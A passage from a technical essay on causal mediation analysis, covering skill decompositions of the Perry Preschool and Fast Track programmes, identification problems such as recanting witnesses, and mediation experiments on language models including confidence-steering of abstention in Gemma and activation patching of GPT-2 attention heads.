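T is 1 for programme children and 0 for the rest, the θs are the three skills, and X stands for background characteristics from before the programme. Each α is the effect of one skill on the outcome, and τ is the part of the programme's effect that comes through unmeasured skills. If Δθ is the average change that the programme causes in a skill, then

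total effect = τ + α₁Δθ₁ + α₂Δθ₂ + α₃Δθ₃

Suppose the programme improves behaviour by 0.4 units and each unit prevents five arrests. Behaviour then gets the credit for two arrests.

The estimation has three steps.

1. Reduce the data. Heckman and colleagues started with 46 measures and kept 13. IQ tests at ages seven, eight and nine represent cognition. Seven teacher ratings, on matters such as stealing, swearing and aggression towards other children, represent externalizing behaviour, and three more, such as whether the child shows initiative, represent academic motivation. Factor analysis treats each group of measures as noisy readings of one underlying skill.
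2. Compute a score for each child on each skill.
3. Regress each adult outcome on the scores, separately for males and females, and correct the coefficients for the noise that remains in the scores.

Correcting for measurement error matters because error in a mediator usually shrinks its coefficient, and in some of the Perry measures error made up as much as 80% of the variance. When Heckman and colleagues used plain averages of the ratings, without the correction, they usually attributed a smaller share of the programme's effects to behaviour.

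### Shares of the adult effects

| Outcome | Sex | Programme effect | Skill with a notable share | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, ages 27 and 40 | Male | 4.2 fewer lifetime arrests by 40, for example | Externalizing behaviour | 20–60% |
| Crime, ages 27 and 40 | Female | 0.38 fewer felony arrests by 40, for example | Externalizing behaviour | about 40–60% |
| Monthly income, age 27 | Male | $876 more | Externalizing behaviour | about 20% |
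| Employment, age 40 | Male | 20 percentage points higher | Externalizing behaviour | about 20% |
| Tobacco use, age 27 | Male | 12 percentage points lower | Externalizing behaviour | about 40% |
| Achievement test, age 8 | Female | 0.57 SD higher | Academic motivation | about 30% |

Cognition accounts for little of the programme's effect, although it does matter for some outcomes. Among men, the coefficient for income at age 27 is larger for cognition (0.97) than for behaviour (0.70). But the programme had almost no effect on boys' IQ at ages seven to nine, so multiplying that effect by the coefficient gives a result close to zero. Academic motivation improved significantly only among girls.

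The shares are imprecise. The one-sided p-values for the contribution of behaviour are 0.089 for income and 0.085 for employment, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. The published charts also set to zero any contribution in the opposite direction to the total effect. For example, among boys with equal other skills, those who behaved better did slightly worse on the achievement test at 14, so improved behaviour should make a negative contribution to the programme's effect on that test. Heckman and colleagues report that the contributions set to zero are small and statistically insignificant.

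The shares also depend on how each skill is measured. When achievement tests replaced IQ tests, cognition appeared more important. Heckman and colleagues consider this misleading, because personality also affects achievement scores. *Mental Health and Social Development Effects of the Abecedarian Approach* cites a different model, in which cognitive advantage, social adjustment and motivation together account for 77.94% of Perry's effect on years of education at age 21. The two analyses don't conflict, because they use different outcomes, but their percentages depend on the choice of measures and outcomes as well as on the programme.

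### The assumption about unmeasured skills

The lottery supports the estimate of each Δθ but not of each α. Heckman and colleagues acknowledge that changes in measured skills may be proxies for changes in unmeasured ones. They assume that measured and unmeasured skills are independent among untreated children, and that the programme changes the level of a skill without changing how much a unit of that skill affects later outcomes.

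Under these assumptions, if the programme's gains in unmeasured skills were correlated with its gains in measured skills, the estimated coefficients would generally differ between the programme and control groups. Heckman and colleagues tested for this and found no significant difference.

This is better than leaving the assumption untested, but the sample is very small. Among men, the coefficient of behaviour on lifetime arrests is −4.7, with a one-sided p-value of 0.03, which implies a standard error of about 2.5. If each group contributes half of the 59 men in that regression, the difference between the two groups' coefficients has a standard error of about 5. To be significantly different, the coefficients would have to differ by about 10, which is twice the size of the coefficient for men.

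The test also misses any trait that biases both groups equally, like diligence in the calculus course. For example, a calm household might make a boy better behaved at school and less likely to be arrested later, whether or not he attended the programme.

### Effects in the poorest families

Xie, Near and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous treatment effects on Children's cognitive/non-cognitive skills*, questioned the focus on the average child. They combined the Perry data with a national survey from 1964–65 to estimate how likely a child of a given background was to be in the Perry study. Using this likelihood as a measure of disadvantage, they sorted 110 of the Perry children into three groups and compared programme and control children within each group.

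| Cognitive scores | All children (SD) | Least disadvantaged | Middle | Most disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–5 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Ages 7–9 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Ages 10–14 | 0.18 | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

The average cognitive effect had largely disappeared by ages 10–14, but among the 51 most disadvantaged children it was still 0.62 SD and statistically significant. Their academic motivation also rose by about 0.6 SD, while the other groups showed no significant change. This weakens the claim that Perry worked without a lasting cognitive gain. However, the disagreement is partly about what counts as cognition, because Xie and colleagues measured it after age five with achievement tests, which Heckman and colleagues treat as an outcome of both cognition and personality.

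Xie and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis on the 51 children. They attributed 116% of the programme's effect on cognitive scores at ages 7–9 to cognitive scores at ages 3–5, and 55% to academic motivation at ages 6–7. These shares add up to 171% because the analysis counts part of the effect twice. In the model, early cognition raises motivation, and both raise later scores.

The analysis assumes sequential ignorability. Xie and colleagues tested how a hidden confounder would change the results if its frequency differed by 10 percentage points between treated and untreated children. The share of the effect mediated by early cognition stayed significant even when the confounder shifted later scores by two standard deviations. The other mediation effects stayed significant only if it shifted the outcome by less than about half a standard deviation. The researchers had also dropped paths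 that were not statistically significant, and in such a small sample, this selection tends to leave paths whose strength is overestimated.

### Fast Track

Fast Track, an early-1990s programme for high-risk children in four American communities, had a larger sample than Perry. *How does the Fast Track intervention prevent adverse outcomes in young adulthood?* decomposed the programme's effects in a sample of 891 children. About a third of the effect on later crime came through better social and self-regulation skills at ages 6–11. That share is within the range Heckman and colleagues found for men in Perry.

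*Fast Track Intervention Effects and Mechanisms of Action Through Established Adulthood* estimated direct and indirect effects again when the participants were 31. It found favourable indirect effects through interpersonal skills on crime, substance use, full-time employment and other outcomes, but no significant indirect effect through academic skills. However, neither the programme's total effect nor its direct effect was significant.

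An opposite direct effect could have cancelled the indirect effects. But confounded coefficients may be the better explanation, as in the preschool mathematics trial, because socially skilled children differ from other children in many ways.

### When the programme changes the confounder

A programme that changes several skills can also change a confounder, as tutoring did when it raised confidence. Perry's home visits may have changed how mothers raised their children, which could improve a child's behaviour at seven and also prevent arrests at 25 in other ways. Heckman and colleagues mention another possibility, that the early rise in IQ permanently improved personality skills before fading.

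Suppose a preschool programme raises motivation, L, by one unit, and affects later test scores, M, and adult monthly earnings, Y, only by raising motivation. Each unit of motivation adds 2 points to test scores and, by routes other than test scores, $300 to monthly earnings. Each test point adds another $100 to monthly earnings. The programme's total effect on monthly earnings is $500, of which $200 comes through test scores.

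A researcher who leaves motivation out of the regression will overestimate the effect of test scores, because children with high scores are also more motivated. If motivation accounts for two-thirds of the variation in scores within each group, the regression estimate is $200 per test point. The estimated indirect effect is then 2 × $200 = $400, twice the true value.

Including motivation in both regressions produces the opposite error. Among equally motivated children, the programme does not change test scores, so the estimated indirect effect is zero. The adjustment has removed the effect the researcher wanted to measure, which runs from the programme through motivation and then test scores to earnings.

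A better choice of regressions would give the right answer in this linear example, but in general no adjustment will. The total indirect effect requires Y(1, M(0)), in which a child's motivation is L(1) where it affects earnings directly and L(0) where it determines the test score, and we never observe both in the same child.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the standard name for such a variable, "recanting witness", compares it to a witness who gives one account for one path and a different one for another. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that, in a causal graph without hidden variables, the effect along a set of paths is identified if and only if those paths have no recanting witness.

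The problem arises in medicine too. An HIV drug can have toxic side effects that make patients less likely to keep taking it and directly harm their health. According to *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy in the Nigeria PEPFAR Program* (2014), the Baron and Kenny regressions do not reveal the problem.

### Two worlds with the same data

The data can fail to settle the matter, as a small example proves. Suppose L, M and Y are each 0 or 1. L is 1 for a child who prefers words and 0 for one who prefers numbers, M records which subject she does better in, and Y is 1 if she later earns a high income.

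- In each arm of the trial, L is a fair coin: half the children have 1 and half have 0.
- M equals L, unless an experimenter sets M to something else.
- Y is 1 only if the child is in the programme and L equals M.

In world A, the programme never changes a child's preference, so L(1) = L(0). In world B, it reverses every child's preference, so L(1) = 1 − L(0).

An experimenter who randomises only the programme finds that L is a fair coin in both arms, M equals L, and Y is 1 for every programme child and 0 for every control child. If she also sets M at random, control children still have Y = 0, and programme children have Y = 1 whenever L(1) equals the value she set. Each observation depends on L(1) alone or on L(0) alone, and both are fair coins in both worlds, so every frequency she could record is the same in A as in B.

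The effects differ. A programme child left alone has M(1) = L(1), so Y(1, M(1)) = 1 in both worlds. To get Y(1, M(0)), we set M to L(0) while her preference stays at L(1).

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between L(1) and L(0) | equal | opposite |
| Y(1, M(1)) | 1 | 1 |
| Y(1, M(0)) | 1 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect | 0 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0 | 0 |

The total effect is 1 in both worlds. The total indirect effect is 0 in A and 1 in B, where it consists entirely of mediated interaction. The data are identical in both worlds, so we cannot determine which answer is right with any statistical method, however large the sample.

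Seeing both L(0) and L(1) for a single child would show which world is the real one. If the two values matched, it would be world A. No one can see both values for a child, though rerunning a neural network can reveal both.

### What each reply gives up

The simplest reply is to assume that the treatment and the mediator do not interact for any individual, so the programme would add the same amount to a child's earnings whatever her test score. The natural direct effect then equals the controlled direct effect, and the rest of the total effect is indirect. An experiment that randomises both variables can estimate the controlled direct effect. The earnings example satisfies this assumption, so the researcher can include motivation in the earnings regression only. She finds that each test point adds $100 to earnings, multiplies this by the programme's full effect of 2 points, and gets the correct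 indirect effect of $200.

This reply rules out mediated interaction, which was half of the gain in the tutoring example. It is also hard to check. In the two worlds, programme children have an average Y of 1/2 whether the experimenter sets M to 0 or 1, so a test would show no interaction between programme and mediator. A researcher who relied on this test would report direct and indirect effects of 1/2 each, which is wrong in both worlds. She could discover the problem by recording L, because the effect of M has opposite signs for children with L = 1 and L = 0.

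Interventional effects need no such assumption. In both worlds, M is distributed like a fair coin flip in the programme group and in the control group. Replacing a random draw from one group's values with a draw from the other's therefore changes nothing, so the interventional indirect effect is 0. The interventional direct effect is 1/2, so the two effects together account for only half of the total effect.

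The answer is correct, but the question is about assigning test scores by lottery. The effect can also be nonzero when nobody gains through the mediator, as with the two kinds of tutored pupil. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) proves this for treatments that change a confounder. This seems a serious drawback if the aim is to explain how a programme worked, and a smaller one if a school is choosing a policy. According to *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026), interventional and natural effects are equal when L and M do not interact, but the simpler assumption may then be enough.

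Researchers can also settle for a narrower effect that they can identify from the data. The HIV study estimated the effect through adherence that does not involve toxicity. In the preschool example, this would be the effect through test scores that does not pass through motivation, which would be zero because the programme raises scores only by raising motivation.

Hong, Yang and Qin (2021), in *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies*, keep the original question and accept a range of answers. They use a trial in Riverside, California, that assigned 694 welfare applicants with young children to either a programme that pushed them to find work or a control group. The mediator is whether a mother found a job within two years, and the outcome is her depression. The programme raised employment from 40% to 65%. It also reduced mothers' welfare payments in the first year, and those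 payments may affect both employment and depression.

For a mother in the programme, the researchers know her actual payments but not what she would have received without it. They predict the missing amount from her background and actual payments, assuming a value for the correlation between the two amounts. They then reweight the programme mothers so that their employment resembles what it would have been without the programme. They repeat the calculation for 20 values of the correlation, because information from before the trial limited it only to between −0.86 and 0.98.

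The indirect effect through employment was −0.11 SD before the adjustment and between −0.15 and −0.12 SD after it, where negative values mean less depression. The unadjusted estimate was not statistically significant, but the adjusted estimate was significant for most values of the correlation. Leaving out welfare payments had therefore made the benefit of employment look somewhat smaller.

The method gives a range instead of a single answer, and it works only if researchers have measured the post-treatment confounder. It still assumes that nothing else confounds employment and depression. For continuous confounders it also assumes roughly normal distributions, and Hong and colleagues found the results unreliable in simulations with a strongly skewed confounder. The range can also be too wide to help. In the two worlds, the indirect effect is 0 if the correlation between L(0) and L(1) is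 1, and it is 1 if the correlation is −1, so the same reasoning would allow every value from 0 to 1.

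## Confidence and abstention: a regression decomposition inside a language model

An experimenter can rerun a language model on the same question in both conditions, but some researchers analyse such experiments with regressions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's confidence determines when it declines to answer. They attributed 67.1% of the effect of steering to confidence.

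### The task and the steering vector

The experiment used 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. In the first phase, the model had to choose one of the four answers. In the second, it could also choose option 5 to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

Confidence was the probability the model gave each option number as its next token. Language models are often overconfident, so Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to match the model's accuracy on 1,000 other questions. The rescaling does not change which option has the highest probability.

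The steering experiment used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly in the second phase and calculated the margin between its confidence in the best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The steering vector is the average activation at the last token of the prompt on 25 questions with a large margin, minus the same average on 25 questions with a small margin.

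They then added or subtracted this vector while the model worked on 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them. Across layers 30 to 40, the strongest subtraction raised the rate to 66.5% and the strongest addition lowered it to 7.0%.

### The mediation estimates

The treatment is steering strength, from −2 to 2, and the outcome is whether the model abstains. Because the outcome is yes or no, Kumaran and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds (or logit), the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of abstaining. The total effect was −0.82 log-odds per unit of steering, or about −3.3 over the four units from −2 to 2, which matches the drop in the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%.

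The analysis extends Baron and Kenny's product of coefficients to two mediators:

- The net confidence shift is the change in confidence in the best answer minus the change in confidence in abstaining, both relative to the unsteered run.
- The policy shift is the change in the predicted probability of abstaining at a given level of confidence.

Each unit of steering raised the net confidence shift by 0.11, and the coefficient of that shift on abstention was −5.15. The product of the unrounded values is about −0.55. For policy, the corresponding figures were −0.0038 and 56.6.

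| Path | Estimate | Share of −0.82 | Share of −1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through confidence | −0.55 | 67% | 50% |
| Through policy | −0.22 | 26% | 20% |
| Direct | −0.32 | 39% | 29% |
| Sum | −1.09 | 133% | 100% |

Kumaran and colleagues report that the two indirect paths together account for 93.3% of the total effect. That would leave about 7% for the direct effect, but they estimate it at 39% of the total.

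### Why the parts exceed the total

In a linear regression, the products and the direct effect add up to the total effect. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in a logistic regression, but they still consider the relative contributions interpretable.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Steering raises abstention from 10% to 50% on the easy ones and from 50% to 90% on the hard ones. In both groups the odds rise ninefold, so the log-odds rise by 2.20. Over all questions, abstention rises from 30% to 70%, so the odds rise only 5.4-fold and the log-odds by 1.69. Adding difficulty to the regression therefore increases the coefficient on steering from 1.69 to 2.20. Yet steering does not change a question's difficulty, so difficulty is neither a mediator nor a confounder here.

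Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis* explains that logistic regression fixes the unexplained variance at 3.29, so the scale of all the coefficients grows when a new predictor explains more of the outcome. Mood's *Logistic Regression* warns against comparing log-odds across models with different predictors. The 67.1% figure relies on such a comparison, because the −0.55 comes partly from a model with the mediators and the −0.82 comes from a model without them.

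Dividing by the sum of the parts gives 50%. *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion* uses this denominator for rare outcomes, but abstention is not rare in this experiment. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* sets the limit for a rare outcome at a prevalence of 10%, and says the product and difference methods are unlikely to agree for common outcomes. Here, subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves −0.50 for both indirect paths together, or 61%, while the product method gives 93%.

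Most of the discrepancy seems to come from the policy mediator. When Kumaran and colleagues repeated the analysis with a control for question difficulty, they reported only the confidence path. In that analysis, the indirect and direct effects sum to −0.89, close to the total effect of −0.84.

### What the experimenters assigned

Every question went through the model at every steering strength, so steering's total effect and its effect on measured confidence are both causal. The coefficient of −5.15 has weaker support. It comes from comparing runs with the same steering strength to see whether the model abstained less where its confidence had risen more. Nobody assigned those differences in confidence, just as nobody assigned hours of study in the calculus course.

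Kumaran and colleagues state the assumption that nothing unmeasured confounds steering and abstention, which the design already guarantees. The analysis also requires no confounding between the mediators and abstention. Controlling for difficulty helps with one possible confounder, and the confidence share stayed at about 71% with that control. But difficulty is fixed before steering begins, so controlling for it doesn't address confounding that steering itself creates. The vector could also have a second effect that changes both measured confidence and abstention.

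The way they built the vector makes this likely. The two sets of questions differed in both the model's average confidence in its answer (0.64 against 0.29) and its confidence in abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). The vector may therefore contain general caution or a push towards the token "5". Such a push is possible because, according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the effect of a steering direction depends on how it projects onto the output tokens.

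Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.40, the other three answers 0.12 each and abstention 0.24. Steering then triples the weight of abstention and leaves the other weights unchanged. Because probabilities must add up to 1, abstention rises to 0.49 and the best answer falls to 0.27. The measured net confidence shift is −0.38, and the model abstains. But the best answer still has 53% of the probability that the four answers share, so steering has not changed the answers' probabilities relative to one another.

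The same arithmetic may explain some of the negative correlation (−0.89) between changes in answer confidence and changes in abstention confidence. Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as a coherent redistribution of confidence. Recalculating the steered probabilities over the four answers alone would help show how much of the correlation comes from this arithmetic.

### Mediators computed from the outcome

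A more basic problem is that the confidence mediator and the model's confidence before steering together determine whether it abstains. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when its confidence in abstaining exceeded its confidence in the best answer. The mediator, the net confidence shift, is the change in confidence in the best answer minus confidence in abstaining. In the example, this difference was 0.16 before steering, so the model abstains whenever the shift is below −0.16.

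The mediator and the unsteered margin therefore determine the outcome completely, so a regression that included both could predict every choice, leaving nothing for policy or a direct effect to explain. The reported direct effect of −0.32 cannot represent a route that bypasses these probabilities, because the model has no other way to choose. It probably arises because the regression omits the unsteered margin. The baseline correction subtracts each question's starting point from the mediator but not from the outcome.

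The policy mediator has a similar problem. Kumaran and colleagues fitted two curves that predict abstention from confidence in the best answer, one without steering and one with it. The mediator is the gap between the curves at the confidence observed in a given run, so they used the outcome, abstention, to construct one of its predictors.

This gap is also an estimate of how much steering changes abstention when confidence in the best answer stays the same. The equivalent quantity in the tutoring example was the controlled direct effect. The analysis therefore treats a direct effect as a mediator and then estimates another direct effect alongside it.

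The coefficients are hard to interpret as a mechanism. The policy mediator changes by only about 1.5 percentage points between the extremes of steering. But a coefficient of 56.6 means that a one-point rise multiplies the odds of abstaining by 1.76, enough to take the abstention rate from 28% to about 41%. If the mediator measured a change in the probability of abstaining, a one-point rise should increase the abstention rate by about one point.

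Better regressions on the same data would not solve this. Kumaran and colleagues treat the probability of abstaining as a function of (T − C)/τ, where C is confidence, T is the threshold below which the model tends to abstain, and τ is how gradual the shift to abstaining is. Raising C by 0.2 therefore has the same effect on abstention as lowering T by 0.2. Measured confidence does not distinguish the two either, because it includes the probability of abstaining, which changes in both cases.

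### The other evidence for confidence

The second phase gives better evidence, because it measures confidence separately from abstention, in an earlier run where the model could not abstain. When this confidence was 0.1 higher, OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained less often, by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had about ten times the standardised effect of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text or the strongest measure of the question's content. It also predicted abstention in Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen models, though all these results are still correlations.

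In a fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Raising the threshold made the models abstain more. At a given threshold, each model abstained less on questions where its first-phase confidence was higher. This pattern is expected if the models compare their confidence with the threshold, although the experimenters assigned only the threshold, not the models' confidence.

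This phase also produced evidence against the confidence mediator. When GPT-4o could abstain, its confidence correlated with abstention at −0.91, compared with −0.69 for first-phase confidence, and already reflected the instructed threshold. Kumaran and colleagues call this later confidence "post-decisional" and use first-phase confidence instead. But the mediator in the steering analysis comes from a prompt that offers abstention.

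The swing from 66.5% to 7.0% is the strongest causal result in the study, and it does not depend on the mediation analysis. Something that the vector changes has a large effect on abstention, and a later experiment makes it more likely that this is related to confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, built two vectors in Gemma 4 31B from runs that did not mention abstention. One contrasted high and low stated confidence, and the other contrasted high and low answer probabilities. Each vector still shifted abstention after he removed its overlap with the other. A push towards the abstention token is a less likely explanation for these shifts, because the runs used to build the vectors had no abstention option.

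But what "confidence" means is less clear. Across eight models, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later abstain than of whether its answer was correct. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as reflecting the model's readiness to commit to an answer, which also influences abstention. If so, this readiness is a common cause of stated confidence and abstention, and steering may change it directly.

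A result in the original study fits this interpretation. Activations at the position where the experimenters applied steering contained information about later abstention that neither confidence measure captured. After controlling for both measures, a classifier still ranked a randomly chosen abstention above a randomly chosen answer 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### An experiment that would identify the shares

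A useful first step would be to apply the original vector to the four-option prompt. If the relative probabilities of the answers changed, that would show that steering affects more than the model's willingness to abstain. Moving the abstention option to a different number on each question would test whether steering pushes the model towards the token "5".

To estimate a share, the experimenter needs a mediator that she can set separately from the final choice. One candidate is the component of the activations along a confidence direction, which she could derive from runs without an abstention option. She would record its value in an unsteered run, then steer the model at an earlier layer while resetting only this component to the recorded value. The resulting abstention rate is the average of Y(1, M(0)).

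Suppose steering lowers abstention from 28% to 7%, and resetting the confidence component raises it to 20%. The total indirect effect is then −13 percentage points, or 62% of the total effect of −21 points. Putting the component's steered value into an unsteered run would give the pure indirect effect, and subtracting that from the total indirect effect would give the mediated interaction. These effects are in percentage points of abstention, so they add up without the problems of log-odds.

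Researchers already have the tools for this. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes patching and swap experiments on confidence representations in Gemma 3 27B, the model from the steering study. Finding a component that carries only confidence is harder. In that model, the directions for stated confidence and answer probability overlap so much that Kumaran did not try to steer them separately. Attributing a share of the effect to policy would require another component that sets the threshold without changing confidence. Until someone finds one, any effect of policy should be counted in the direct effect.

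## Attention heads in GPT-2: patching one component at a time

Since 2020, researchers have also run mediation experiments on language models in which they set the mediator themselves, so no hidden trait like diligence can affect both the mediator and the outcome. But they still have to choose what the rest of the model is doing when they set the mediator, and that choice can move a component from 2nd to 142nd in a ranking of 144.

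### The first mediation experiments on language models

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated the parts of a language model as mediators between its input and its output. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. For this prompt, the probability of "he" was 3.1% and that of "she" was 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The change of word is the treatment, an attention head or a neuron (a single number among the activations) is the mediator, and the ratio is the outcome.

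To measure the pure indirect effect through a neuron, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the prompt and gave the neuron the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and kept the neuron at its "nurse" value. They point out that a researcher can produce a network's output under any intervention she can think of.

They measured the effects of attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", replacing "she" with "he". The sum of the single-head effects was nearly the same as the effect of changing all the heads together, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% depending on the model. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, so there was little mediated interaction.

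Neurons behaved differently. In GPT-2 small, the single-neuron effects summed to 4.0, while changing every neuron at once had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap arises because effects are measured as proportional changes in a ratio. Two neurons that each double the ratio have an effect of 1 each, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, credits this work with making causal methods popular in interpretability research. It defines an indirect effect as the change in the output when a researcher changes a component but not the input. The definition does not specify whether that input is the treated or the untreated one.

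### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each position, the model carries forward a list of numbers called the residual stream. An attention head draws mostly on the earlier positions to which it gives high weights (those it "attends" to). Because heads add to the stream rather than replace it, information can also bypass any head and reach later layers.

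Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain how GPT-2 finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John" and equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 across such sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

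One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a behaviour.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
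| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing, using the Previous Token heads' output |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Make the Name Movers attend less to "John", the subject |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy names when the Name Movers are missing |

To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's contribution along only one chosen route. The replacement values came from prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". These prompts have the same grammar as the originals, but no name is repeated, so there is no right answer.

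With every head outside the circuit set to its average over such prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. It did less well on a harder test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. For some sets of heads that a search algorithm chose, the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, so the circuit leaves out something that the model can use.

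### Restoring a head and corrupting a head

Let T = 1 be the clean prompt, which contains the names Mary and John, and T = 0 the corrupted prompt, which contains three other names. The outcome Y is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the mediator M is the output of one head. An experimenter can patch in two directions.

To restore a head (researchers call this denoising):

1. Run the clean prompt and save the head's output, M(1).
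2. Run the corrupted prompt and record Y(0, M(0)).
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, insert M(1) at that head, let the later layers recompute, and record Y(0, M(1)).

To corrupt a head (noising):

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the head's output, M(0).
2. Run the clean prompt and record Y(1, M(1)).
3. Run the clean prompt again, insert M(0) at that head, let the later layers recompute, and record Y(1, M(0)).

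*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two procedures measure different quantities. Restoring gives the pure indirect effect, which is the gain from step 2 to step 3. Corrupting gives the total indirect effect (called the natural indirect effect in the paper), which is the loss from step 2 to step 3. These are the two indirect effects from the tutoring example, and they again differ by the mediated interaction.

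They measured both for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts and ranked the 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Mediated interaction | Total indirect effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
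| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting L9H9 in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. Restoring L9H6 gives the second-largest increase (its pure effect), but corrupting it in a clean run makes the model better at the task.

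The functions of the heads suggest why. In a clean run, other heads also copy "Mary", so losing one copy matters less. The Negative Name Movers lower the logit for "Mary", and they probably lower it less when a Name Mover stops writing it, which offsets part of the loss. In a corrupted run, "Mary" is not in the prompt, so no other head can copy it and the Negative Name Movers cannot attend to it. Other heads therefore do little to duplicate or counteract the output of a restored L9H9.

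The opposite is true of L8H6. It steers the Name Movers away from "John", which has no effect in a prompt that contains neither name, but the Name Movers depend on it in a clean run.

Two imaginary circuits show the extremes. Suppose the model answers correctly if at least one of two heads works. Corrupting one head doesn't change the answer, while restoring one after both are corrupted corrects it, so the total effect is 0, the pure effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. If the model needs both heads, the total effect is 1, the pure effect is 0 and the interaction is +1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of the redundant case, in which inserting any single component can flip the answer when removing any single component cannot.

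### How far the rankings disagree

The disagreement between the two measures depends on the task, the model and the choice of corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by each measure and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
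| Indirect object, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a date range with a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a date range with a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They also derive a formula that accounts for much of this pattern. Let δ_M be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that reaches the next step by going around the head. Then

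mediated interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B

where H is the average curvature of the later layers, that is, how far their response departs from a straight line. If the prompts are nearly the same, δ_M and δ_B are small and so is the interaction. If the later layers respond linearly, H is zero and there is no interaction, however different the prompts are.

The subject-verb prompts differ by one word, and their correlation is almost 1. The formula also helps explain why Vig and colleagues, who swapped a single pronoun, found nearly additive effects. The correlation of 0.603 for gender bias looks low for such a small change, but a few heads account for most of the effect in that task, so even small interactions can reorder the many heads whose effects are near zero.

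Using similar prompts makes the measures agree, but partly by hiding some of the mechanism. Swapping the two names leaves a repeated name in the prompt, so patching the heads that detect repetition has less effect. On such prompts, none of the four Induction heads ranks in the top 26 even by total effect, whereas one of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three new names.

The artificial models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods can also lack interaction. Of 129 small transformers that a compiler built from known programs, 99 had essentially no interaction at any component. A method that works well on these could still fail on a trained model.

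### The heads that each measure misses

Suppose a researcher ranks the heads by total indirect effect and keeps the top 26, the size of the published circuit. She recovers 19 of the circuit's heads and misses the Name Mover L9H6, four backup heads and both Negative Name Movers. Only one of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers is among those missed, but all four rank lower by total indirect effect (15–128) than by pure indirect effect (4–12).

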